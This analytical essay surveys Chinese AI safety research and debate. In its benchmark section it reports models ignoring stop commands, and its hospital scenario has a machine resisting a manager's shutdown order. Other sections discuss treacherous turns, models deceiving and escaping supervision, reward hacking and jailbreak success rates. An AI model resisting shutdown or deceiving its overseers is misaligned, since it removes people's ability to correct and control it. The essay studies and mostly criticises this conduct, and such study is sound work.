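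The group's better argument comes from biology. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, Zeng and colleagues trace morality to the care that mammals give their young, which gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They want machines to develop in a similar order. A machine would first learn to perceive its own body, remember its experiences and recognise what its actions cause. It would then acquire theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. After that it would develop affective empathy, so that another's distress would affect it somewhat as its own would. Moral intuition would develop from these abilities, and moral reasoning would then develop from that intuition.

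Researchers have already built parts of this. *BrainCog* (2022) describes the group's software platform, which uses networks whose units send brief pulses, as brain cells do, and reports experiments on self-perception and theory of mind. In *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), agents on a grid noticed when another agent was in danger because of a false belief, and rescued it. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao (2024) added emotional empathy to agents of this kind.

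### Smashing the vat

The most informative of these experiments is based on a story that Chinese children learn at school. When Sima Guang, later a famous historian, was a boy, another child fell into a large water vat, and Sima smashed the vat to save the child. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a grid world in which an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 for every step. The grid contained vats, some with a simulated person trapped inside. The agent could smash any vat next to it, but it got no reward for saving people and no penalty for breaking vats.

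The agent could also fall into a vat and be stuck there until the end of the round, which gave it experience of being trapped. It used its own experience to estimate how well it could do from each position if it had various other goals, chosen at random. Being stuck is bad for nearly all of these goals, so the agent could recognise that a trapped person was badly off by imagining itself in that person's position. Tong and colleagues turned these estimates into two extra rewards, a penalty for damage and a bonus for helping.

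They then trained agents with different combinations of rewards. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of people rescued and the second is the share of vats left intact.

| Layout | Goal only | Goal and damage penalty | Goal and empathy bonus | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way | –, 3.8% | –, 99.5% | –, 0.7% | –, 99.2% |
| Person in a vat in the way | 98.7%, 1.3% | 0.3%, 99.7% | 100%, 0% | 99.8%, 0.2% |
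| Person in a vat to one side | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 99.8%, 0.2% | 99.8%, 0.2% |
| Rescue that may break an extra vat | 3.5%, 97.3% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 56.1% | 99.7%, 51.9% |

With all three rewards, the agent left empty vats alone and took detours to free people. In the last layout it took a longer route, which Tong and colleagues say it did to avoid breaking a second vat. Their figures don't support this very well, since the agent with no damage penalty left slightly more vats intact.

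The second row of the table shows that good behaviour is not a reliable sign of good values. The agent that pursued only its goal rescued 98.7 per cent of the people because they were in its way, and moving the vat to one side reduced the figure to zero.

The experiment takes its ranking of values, life above property, from Sima Guang's story. Hardly anyone would dispute that ranking, so the story is a good first test but an easy one. The method also relies on people and agents disliking the same things. Zeng and colleagues hope that empathy will lead machines to treat others as they would want others to treat them, a rule with versions in both Confucius and the Gospels. Zhu's essay contains a good reason to be cautious about this. His students used the pressure on different parts of the body to calculate which chairs people find comfortable, and he pointed out that a robot would experience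 the same chair very differently. A robot that offered guests the seat it would like for itself might therefore make them uncomfortable.

### Adapting to each other

In 2025, Zeng and colleagues proposed "co-alignment", which combines inner values with outside supervision. Automated tests would look for differences between a system's values and people's, trace the causes of those differences and help correct them. People would make the final decision. The rules would change as machines became more capable and as human morals developed.

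Eventually people would have to change too. The group expects superintelligent machines to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and sees no good reason why they should keep conventional human values. People and machines would therefore work out the values of a "symbiotic society" together. In a first draft of its principles, people owe AI empathy and respect for its privacy; AI owes people altruism, safety and acceptance of constraints; and both owe each other trust and respect for different kinds of intelligence. Less capable systems would not help draft these values because they would be unable to contribute.

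Co-alignment allows for the possibility that human values may be flawed and that a wiser machine might notice. But it is hard to tell whether a machine has improved on human values or merely drifted away from them, particularly if its supervisors understand less than it does. The same paper envisages a superintelligence that remains "fundamentally human-centric", which is in tension with the expectation that it will move beyond human values.

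No one has built a system of this kind, so the group's measurements concern ordinary language models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk into 94 categories, from hate speech to self-replication, and tests 22 models from American and Chinese companies. Most models refused nearly all plainly harmful requests, but they differed more when jailbreaks were used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, gave harmful answers 45.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent for the ordinary V3.2. The group infers that improving a model's reasoning can make it less safe, although the Tsinghua team behind STAIR made a model safer by training it to reason.

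The test closest to Zeng's concerns measured whether a model would stop when told to. Tong and colleagues wrote it because no standard one existed. They gave models long tasks with strong incentives to finish, then a human command to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply in 2 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 33 per cent, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in 100 per cent. (Two other entries, 0.11 and 0.09, look like fractions rather than percentages.) Gemini 3 Pro had given harmful answers to only 3.5 per cent of the jailbreaks, so a model's record of refusing harmful requests is a poor guide to whether it will stop when told to.

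Tong and colleagues describe the failures as "goal fixation" and call for aligning a model's deeper behaviour, not only its wording. A failure rate of 100 per cent may also mean that some models misread the format of the test. Either way, the results are mixed evidence for Zeng's theory. They support the worry that polite models may ignore their supervisors, but Claude, which lacks the brain-inspired self that the theory requires, had a failure rate of only 2 per cent. The group has not published a comparable test of its own empathic agents.

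### When a sincere machine disagrees

Suppose the hospital's machine really cares about patients. The manager tells it to close a ward overnight, and it predicts that two people will die if it does. It explains this, but the manager thinks the prediction is wrong, repeats the order, and then tells the machine to shut down. If the machine obeys, two people may die needlessly, but if it refuses, the manager has lost control of it and nobody can correct it if its prediction was wrong. Caring about patients makes the machine more likely to refuse, because it cannot protect them once it is off.

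Zhu's scouts would never get into this position, because they would treat the repeated order as evidence that they had misjudged the manager's priorities, and give more weight to saving money. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) points out that the scout game has one true set of values, held by the person, and describes a different set-up in which the person and the robot each have their own. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found in simulations of such disagreements that conflicting values reduced people's trust in the robot only when the risk was high, as it often is in a hospital.

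The agent in Zhu's essay has a value function of its own, so it could disagree with its operator. Zhu does not directly address this conflict with human control, and he discusses only values that nearly everyone shares, such as liking a clean bedroom. His answer has to be inferred from what he says about conversation. The machine and its operator should explain themselves to each other until they reach a consensus, and the machine should consider how others would judge its choice. This would resolve many disputes, especially those that come from a misunderstanding. But Zhu also writes that people with different values cannot communicate, let alone learn from each other, and considering how others would judge does not settle the matter when those others, such as patients and managers, would judge differently.

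In later work he has given agents some independence from the people or programs they deal with. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes agents trained to help others with gifts but avoid exploitation by adjusting their generosity to each relationship. This is sensible among equals, but an operator would have more reason to worry about a machine that decides who deserves its cooperation.

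Zeng and colleagues answer the objection. They accept that a machine acting on its own idea of justice will often get people's priorities wrong in a dilemma, so people should give it red lines and priorities, and correct it when necessary. In the hospital, the machine should therefore give its warning and obey. Inner values make this control more effective, because a machine that understands why human safety matters can apply a red line to cases that people did not foresee.

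This is a reasonable answer for machines that people can still overrule. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because the group's case for inner values began with the claim that people will be unable to supervise it. The group's response is to start early, comparing present AI to a child who should acquire a sense of self and empathy while adults are still in charge, so that the values last when they no longer are. Zeng and colleagues admit that even then nothing guarantees harmony. They also note that theory of mind, which helps a machine to understand people, would help it to deceive them. People would have to judge whether the approach had worked while they still controlled the machine. At that stage, a machine pursuing only its goal might behave just as well, like the agent that rescued people because their vat was in its way.

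## Academicians on loss of control

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in January 2018 that scientists should not develop "strong AI", so that no machine could have goals its operators do not share. Several of China's most senior computer scientists have since warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Others equally senior think this fear rests on a misunderstanding of what computers are.

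### A dispute about strong AI

Strong AI (*qiang rengong zhineng*, 强人工智能) can mean a system that handles most of the tasks people can, which English-speaking researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). It can also mean a conscious machine. Chinese writers often switch between the two meanings, and much of the dispute depends on which one they intend.

Zhou published his article in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as arguing that progress in AI has come from narrow systems, that mainstream researchers do not aim at strong AI, and that scientists should not actively work on it. Zhou gave his reasons at a forum, which Zhao (2022) recorded for a scientific journal in *Inspired, but not mimicking*. He said that computer scientists want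 tools that obey and help people, so they have no need to create self-conscious organisms that might disobey or even replace people. He compared AI to aircraft, whose inventors took inspiration from birds without copying how they fly.

If consciousness would add nothing useful to a machine, this argument holds even when the chance of conscious machines replacing humans is small. But Zhou assumes that researchers would know when they were close to building one. He Sheng, a neuroscientist at the same forum, pointed out that science has no good definition of consciousness, which makes it hard to test for. Developers could also follow Zhou's advice and still end up with a machine that doesn't follow orders. In the tests by Zeng Yi's group, the models that ignored an order to stop came from companies that were trying to make useful tools.

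Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied in the next issue of the magazine. He wrote that humanity would not be satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. Logogram traces his interest in the subject to a 2015 article on a machine "superbrain", which he hoped would be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted he might be too optimistic. His reply to Zhou is a prediction about what people will choose to do. People don't always build what they can. For example, scientists have so far mostly refrained from cloning human beings.

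### The 2021 paper on countermeasures

Huang then worked on making strong AI safer, and co-wrote a 2021 paper with Liu, Gao Wen (an academician of engineering) and four others. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a consulting project on AI strategy, so it was partly advice to the state. The team complained that Chinese researchers and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the *anquan* of AGI.

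Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so a doctor who uses one for diagnosis can judge its reliability only from statistics. Algorithms and hardware fail in unexpected ways, as when a European rocket failed because its hardware could not hold a number that the software produced. And an AGI might develop a consciousness that people cannot control. Its designers would choose the starting point, but the AGI could then write the rules of its own development and improve itself until the designers no longer understood it.

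The paper's most important claim is that an AGI's good conduct in early tests does not show how it will behave later, because it can analyse its situation and adjust its behaviour. The team compares an AGI to an agent who works for an employer but may have other aims. They take the term "treacherous turn" from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it means that a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough.

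This argument against testing holds only for a machine that almost never gives itself away. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is only pretending to share their aims. If a pretender would pass every test, as a sincere system does, the chance is still 10 per cent after 1,000 passes. But if a pretender gives itself away in one test out of 100, and the tests are independent, 1,000 passes reduce the chance to about 1 in 200,000. Present systems give themselves away quite often, which is how researchers know about their deceptions.

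Liu and colleagues propose a machine with two networks, one that learns values and a second that chooses actions under the first's guidance. They think engineers could not reliably restrict what the first network learns, so they would attach explicit rules to the second and check each action against them. A separate system would monitor the machine's behaviour over time and interrupt it when it departed from the right values. They also recommend international cooperation and common standards for models, training, data and safety.

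The team would also choose the machine's motives in advance, and discusses four methods from Bostrom's book. Designers could write down rules or goals, limit the machine's ambitions, start with a well-motivated system and make it more intelligent, or specify a process by which it works out its own norms. The team acknowledges that a machine with the goal of making people smile might do so by stimulating their facial muscles, and that a system that becomes much more intelligent may lose its original motives.

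These difficulties also affect the paper's remedies. Checking each action against a rule requires a definition of harm, which formal verification also lacks, and Liu and colleagues say that writing rules for every situation seems impossible. Zeng's group objects that supervision fails once a machine is much cleverer than its supervisors, and this would apply to an outside monitor. Liu and colleagues recommend building AGI on "meta-learning", in which a system learns how to learn, but conclude that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. Logogram adds that the researchers call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give a machine human values, but soon afterwards write that only a complete simulation of the brain could reproduce how people acquire them.

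The paper is better as a warning than as a design. It brought the main Western arguments about superintelligence into a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and concluded that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic. Its weakest assumption is that the danger arrives with consciousness. Logogram suggests that the authors use "consciousness" partly to mean a system's awareness of its situation and its ability to scheme. On that reading, the argument requires only a machine that pursues goals and can predict what its supervisors will do, whether or not it is conscious.

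### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have issued many of their warnings jointly with foreign scientists. Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In October 2023 he and Yao founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

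The participants sign a statement at each meeting. In Oxford they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to require registration of the most capable models. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its makers. In Venice that September they asked countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on ways to verify each other's safety claims.

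Yao, Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan explained their reasons at greater length in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper they co-authored in *Science* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the fact that companies are building general systems that act and pursue goals by themselves. Nobody knows how to make sure that these goals are the intended ones. A capable system with the wrong goals, whether or not it is conscious, might gain people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to other computers, after which the loss of control could be irreversible.

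In the statement from the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories claimed that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* observes that earlier statements had placed this danger mostly in the future. The signatories asked developers to demonstrate that their systems were safe, governments to agree on red lines that others could verify, and funders to support AI that is safe by design. They included Yao, Xue, Hinton, the former diplomat Fu Ying, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

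The London meeting, held at the Royal Society in April 2026, was mainly about the misuse of AI. In their statement, participants predicted that groups with very few resources would acquire some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They wrote that AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that they outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. The participants mentioned loss of control only as one of the wider risks to come.

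The London requests are also more detailed than the earlier ones. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release, and would write them into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. Defenders would get early access to dangerous models to repair flaws first, and other users might have to prove their identity. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders. The signatories want every leading AI country to be able to test models for itself, and place a particular responsibility on the United States and China.

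The English text refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, about a tenth of the money and ten times the lives. Neither version includes a calculation for these figures, which are probably best read as rhetoric.

### Zhang Ya-Qin's forecast

Zhang Ya-Qin is as enthusiastic about AI as he is worried. In a 2025 editorial for the journal *Science & Technology Review*, titled "Seize the great opportunity of AI" in translation, he writes that the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months and that the cost of running a model falls by 90% each year. He expects more than 10% of new cars to be able to drive themselves by 2030, and robots to approach human dexterity around 2035.

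The same trends worry Zhang. Agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, are harder to predict than chatbots, and many interacting agents could set off chain reactions. The harm would be much greater if agents ran power grids or laboratories. Zhang also writes that models increasingly deceive people, escape constraints and resist supervision, most noticeably when a new version appears. He rates the risk that someone will use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "medium", up from "low", but does not describe a scale or test behind the ratings.

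He repeated these warnings in a lecture given in December 2025 and published in March 2026. According to AI Safety in China, he said that general AI would take another 15 to 20 years. This sounds more relaxed than the London statement because Zhang's definition of general AI is demanding. It must master the physical world as well as information, and it also requires progress in "biological intelligence", which includes links between brains and computers. A system could become dangerous long before it met that definition, for example by writing software that attacks a hospital.

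His forecast for the industry is harder to reconcile with the London statement. He expects about 80 per cent of the AI ecosystem to be open source, and welcomes this because it spreads knowledge and lowers the barriers to innovation. The participants in London warned that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that users routinely bypass its safeguards. If both the forecast and the warning are right, developers will no longer be able to withdraw or repair most of the models in circulation.

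### Machines without desires, and people with them

Many Chinese scientists doubt that a machine could want to escape. At the 2022 forum, the psychologist Fu Xiaolan said that people and animals need intelligence to stay alive, whereas computers have no desire to survive and just follow instructions. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang (2019) argues that the danger comes from self-consciousness rather than capacity. He writes that AI would challenge humanity if it could reflect on its own system and remake it under new rules, especially if it could also invent a language as powerful as human ones.

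The doubters are right that intelligence does not automatically bring a will to survive, and that a program can imitate emotion without having any. But a machine can resist being stopped without a will to survive. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it will defend its queen, because losing the queen makes winning less likely. Similarly, the hospital's machine had to stay on to protect its patients. Zhao Tingyang's condition is also less remote than it sounds, since a program could rewrite its own code without being aware of anything.

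Lin Huimin, the academician who chaired the forum, had a more technical objection. He said that computers can do only what people instruct them to do, and cannot extend their own capabilities because writing programs takes creativity. He cited in support a proof that no computer can generate a program for every possible requirement. The proof is sound, but people can't meet every possible requirement either, and a machine needs to write only some programs to improve itself. The claim that only people can write programs is also wrong, because AI systems now do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, according to Tsinghua AIR.

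Tan Tieniu, an academician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, thinks the danger lies in the user. He told the forum that AI is a devil or an angel depending on who uses it, and named faked video and audio among the most urgent problems. The mathematician Liu Zhuojun added that people should never let an algorithm decide whether to launch a missile. This position has practical advantages, because courts can punish a fraudster and regulators can license a product, whereas nobody knows how to deter a program. The London meeting's attention to criminals and terrorists also suggests that misuse is the more pressing danger now. That doesn't make it the only danger, and access controls that stop a terrorist do nothing about a model that misbehaves for an honest user.

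Zhang Bo belongs to neither side. In a 2022 speech quoted by Logogram, he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that neural networks were unreliable, a problem third-generation AI was meant to fix. He wanted laws and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse, and thorough evaluation and supervision to prevent accidents. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons, but the biological evidence cited in London has made that view hard to defend.

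He also sees a conflict between intelligence and control that better engineering would not remove. He argues that machines cannot become intelligent if they obey completely, so people have to give them some freedom and initiative. But he thinks people would lose control of machines more intelligent than people, so he wants limits on such machines. On this view, a third-generation AI system could be robust and understandable but still hard to control. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risks. That interest hardly explains his doubts about control, because a company gains little by telling customers that the problem has no complete solution.

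### What the leadership heard

Three of these scientists have lectured to China's leaders, but the full text of only one lecture is public. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, told the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that it was a misconception that robots would enslave humanity within 30 years. He said that general AI was still at an early stage and that scientists had a duty to correct public misunderstandings and calm public panic.

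Tan was more worried about China falling behind the United States. He counted 248 high-quality Chinese papers at the frontier of AI research against 1,325 American ones, and reported that China had just over 50,000 of the world's 1.9 million AI professionals. He reminded the legislators of the American ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, which had shown the danger of depending on foreign components. He also said that China was slow to make AI laws, and called for rules on privacy, liability and other risks.

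Tan's case for speed is partly about *kekong* in the national sense, a country's control over its own chips and software. But becoming independent of foreign suppliers doesn't make AI itself easier to control, and rushing may make it harder. Tan also became less confident about general AI. In 2018 he called human-level intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of the field. At the forum in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November, he said that an AI with all of human intelligence was neither possible nor necessary, and should not be a major direction of research.

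Gao Wen lectured to the Politburo in October 2018, three years before his paper on strong AI appeared. The official report of the session covered Xi's remarks but included little about the lecture beyond its subject. Xi called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, but the 2017 plan had already used that language, so his remarks do not show whether Gao discussed machines escaping control.

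Just as little is known about what Zheng Nanning told the Politburo, the country's top 24 officials, in his lecture of April 2025. According to Concordia AI, one slide of his public speech at the World AI Conference three months later dealt with safety. Zheng said that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." He added that companies and countries could gain a temporary advantage by deploying AI quickly, but would probably weaken human oversight and the ability to explain what the systems do. This was a direct reply to the argument for speed. The speech does not show, however, that he told the Politburo the same thing.

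### Reading public warnings

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a belief that China Media Project treats with caution. Statements by leading scientists are a weak basis for claims about China as a whole. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles what leading figures in both countries had said about extreme risks. Such a collection can show that prominent Chinese scientists worry about these risks, but not how many of their colleagues do, because scientists with no opinion on the subject rarely write about it.

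Zeng and Sun (2023) surveyed people in China about strong AI in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. Most respondents thought that it could and should be developed, and most did not expect it before 2050. Zhou's advice to leave strong AI alone was therefore a minority view, at least among these respondents. The survey appeared in March 2023, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

Politics makes individual statements harder to interpret. Logogram argues Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party, and sometimes repeat a message they have been given, but have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. A general warning about losing control carries little risk now that Premier Li Qiang says the same, and may even improve a scientist's standing abroad. A demand to stop or slow down would be more revealing because it conflicts with the national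 aim of leading in AI. Huang Tiejun came close to making one in 2023, when he signed an American open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. Scientists who want China to slow down may keep quiet, but so may those who find the idea of AI escaping human control absurd and do not want to contradict the premier.

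The signatories may still have influence beyond their numbers, because many of them have access to officials. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study found that the China AI Safety and Development Association gave a formal platform to experts, including Fu Ying, who already had strong ties to the government and to foreign colleagues. Before the Shanghai conference, Yao and Hinton met the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo. According to the official account, Chen promised to coordinate development with safety, but the account does not record which dangers the scientists raised.

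Spending is better evidence of conviction than speeches or meetings. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to AI's risks as in developing AI, but he doubts this will happen. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has produced little safety research, according to Logogram. Zhou Bowen's laboratory in Shanghai has produced far more.

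## Alignment research in Beijing and Shanghai

Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai and Yang Yaodong's team at Peking University work on alignment, which they define much as Western researchers do. Unlike Zhang Bo, they accept large language models as they are and try to train them to behave as people intend. Both groups have also modified the Western approach. The Peking team sets a limit on harm during training, while the Shanghai laboratory wants safety to improve at the same pace as capability.

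### Four aims

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, divides alignment into four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Its authors, most of whom work at Peking University, include Song-Chun Zhu and Gao Wen. Robustness here covers a system's goals as well as its abilities, and interpretability also requires the system not to conceal its reasoning. Controllability means that people can direct, correct and shut down the system, and ethicality means that it respects human norms and values.

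The survey adds controllability and robustness to an American standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. A chatbot could meet that standard in every conversation its developers had tried and still fail under a new attack or resist being shut down.

Ji and colleagues trace most misalignment to reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure its trainers chose without doing what they wanted. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the measure is right. In the video game CoinRun, a program seemed to have learned to collect a coin, but when researchers moved the coin, it often ran to the end of the level instead. Zeng's agent that rescued people only when their vat was in its way had a similar fault.

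Since training can fail in these ways, the survey describes alignment as a cycle. In "forward" alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In "backward" alignment, people test the system, examine its internal workings and make rules for its use, then revise the requirements for the next round of training. Regulators and outside auditors therefore do part of the alignment work. A popular Western scheme, which separates choosing the right goal from getting a system to adopt it, leaves them out. Ji and colleagues treat misuse as a wider problem of AI safety rather than of alignment, because a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon may be perfectly aligned with its user.

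The survey doesn't rank its aims, so it is little help when they conflict. In the hospital ward case, controllability requires the machine to obey the manager, but ethicality may require it to refuse. Ji and colleagues could fairly reply that the aims are only intermediate, and that developers have to turn them into requirements for particular settings. But that leaves the hardest decision, which aim takes priority, to whoever writes the requirements.

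*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) examines whether a system can be aligned with values it does not understand. It compares the alignment current models can achieve to fast, unreflective human thinking. The survey's best answer is repeated testing, which can detect a failure of understanding without settling what understanding is.

### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

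Many chatbots learn from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, another model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this model rates highly. But a single choice has to reflect everything people want from an answer. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, and people will weigh helpfulness and safety differently.

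In *Safe RLHF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to judge the helpfulness and harm of answers separately. They used these judgements to train a reward model R, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model C, which scores harm. Workers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm. These marks gave the cost scale a zero, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. The zero is needed to set a limit on harm, because comparisons alone can only rank answers.

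The chatbot then learns to be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays within a limit d. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper, training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] \le d$$

Here x is a request, y is the chatbot's answer, and 𝔼 is the average over many requests and answers. To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues use a standard technique that turns the limit into a price, λ, which is never negative:

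$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\,(C(x,y) - d)\big]$$

Training alternates between changing the chatbot to increase this quantity and changing λ to reduce it. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm, and when the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a risky question in three ways, and the limit d is 0. The last three columns show R − λC, the value to be maximised.

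| Answer | Reward R | Cost C | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Cautious answer | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Full, harmful answer | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −10 |

When harm is given no weight, the chatbot gives the harmful answer. At a weight of 1 it gives the cautious answer, and at a weight of 5 it refuses. A developer who fixed the weight could easily set it too low or too high. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones sacrificed either safety or helpfulness, and even the moderate ones did worse than a weight that adjusted automatically. STAIR, the Tsinghua method, also scores safety and helpfulness separately, but combines them in a fixed formula.

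They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and from the second round they also attacked the model to find new weaknesses. Workers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers to the test questions harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's helpfulness rating rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original. Workers agreed with one another in 69 per cent of cases when they judged helpfulness separately and 67 per cent when they judged harm separately, but in only 62 per cent when they made a single overall choice.

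The method's main weakness is that the limit applies only to the average cost. In the example, λ would settle near 0.5, where the cautious and harmful answers are equally attractive. The chatbot could then give the harmful answer a quarter of the time and still meet the limit, because the average cost would be 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. This would earn it more reward than always giving the cautious answer. Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter goal, that no answer should have a cost above 0, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

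Developers can compensate for this with a tighter limit. If d were −1 in the example, the best policy would be to give only cautious answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that go further, such as HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. Yet every version relies on a model to recognise harm, and no cost limit will stop a harmful answer that the model classifies as safe. The cost model in the third round classified only 86 per cent of answers correctly as safe or unsafe.

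### Why safety training wears off

Safety training follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same Peking team, examined how deeply safety training changes a model and found that models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. The 2025 conference version won a best paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics.

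In one experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of training than to move it forward. They fine-tuned three versions of Meta's Llama, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and saved a copy of each at three points. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards). Training error was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three data sets and three pairs of copies. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the error was 0.159 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.202 going forwards. On safety data the gap was often much smaller, such as 0.273 against 0.281.

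The results are impressively consistent, but the training texts differed between the two directions. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, any model would learn them more easily, whether or not it tended to return to its old behaviour.

In the other experiment, which is closer to what worries developers, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first. But their safety declined faster after a small number of unsafe answers, and they ended up less safe than models with less safety training. The same thing happened when the team trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. In further tests, the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

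To explain this, the team treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A program with limited room will give priority to the largest data set. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far further training pushes a model away from its pre-training data D₁ and its safety data D₂, the theory predicts that

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

If a model had 10,000 times as much pre-training data as safety data, further training would disturb its safety behaviour 10,000 times as much as the behaviour it learned in pre-training. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end and pulled, the weaker one stretches further. The figure of 10,000 is only a rough guide, because the proof treats the model as having learned all its data together, whereas developers train models in stages.

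Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that models resist any change from their starting point, not just alignment. They trained some models to misbehave and found that a few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of the misbehaviour. Bad behaviour learned in training can wear off as quickly as good behaviour. In their tests, models also returned to their starting point quickly however long the earlier training had lasted.

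Huang and colleagues also found that earlier training still affects a model after its behaviour has returned to normal, because the model relearns the earlier behaviour faster. The compression theory does not explain this. The effect helps developers restore lost safeguards, but a repaired model can also become unsafe again after very little bad training. A model's present behaviour therefore does not fully predict how safe it will stay.

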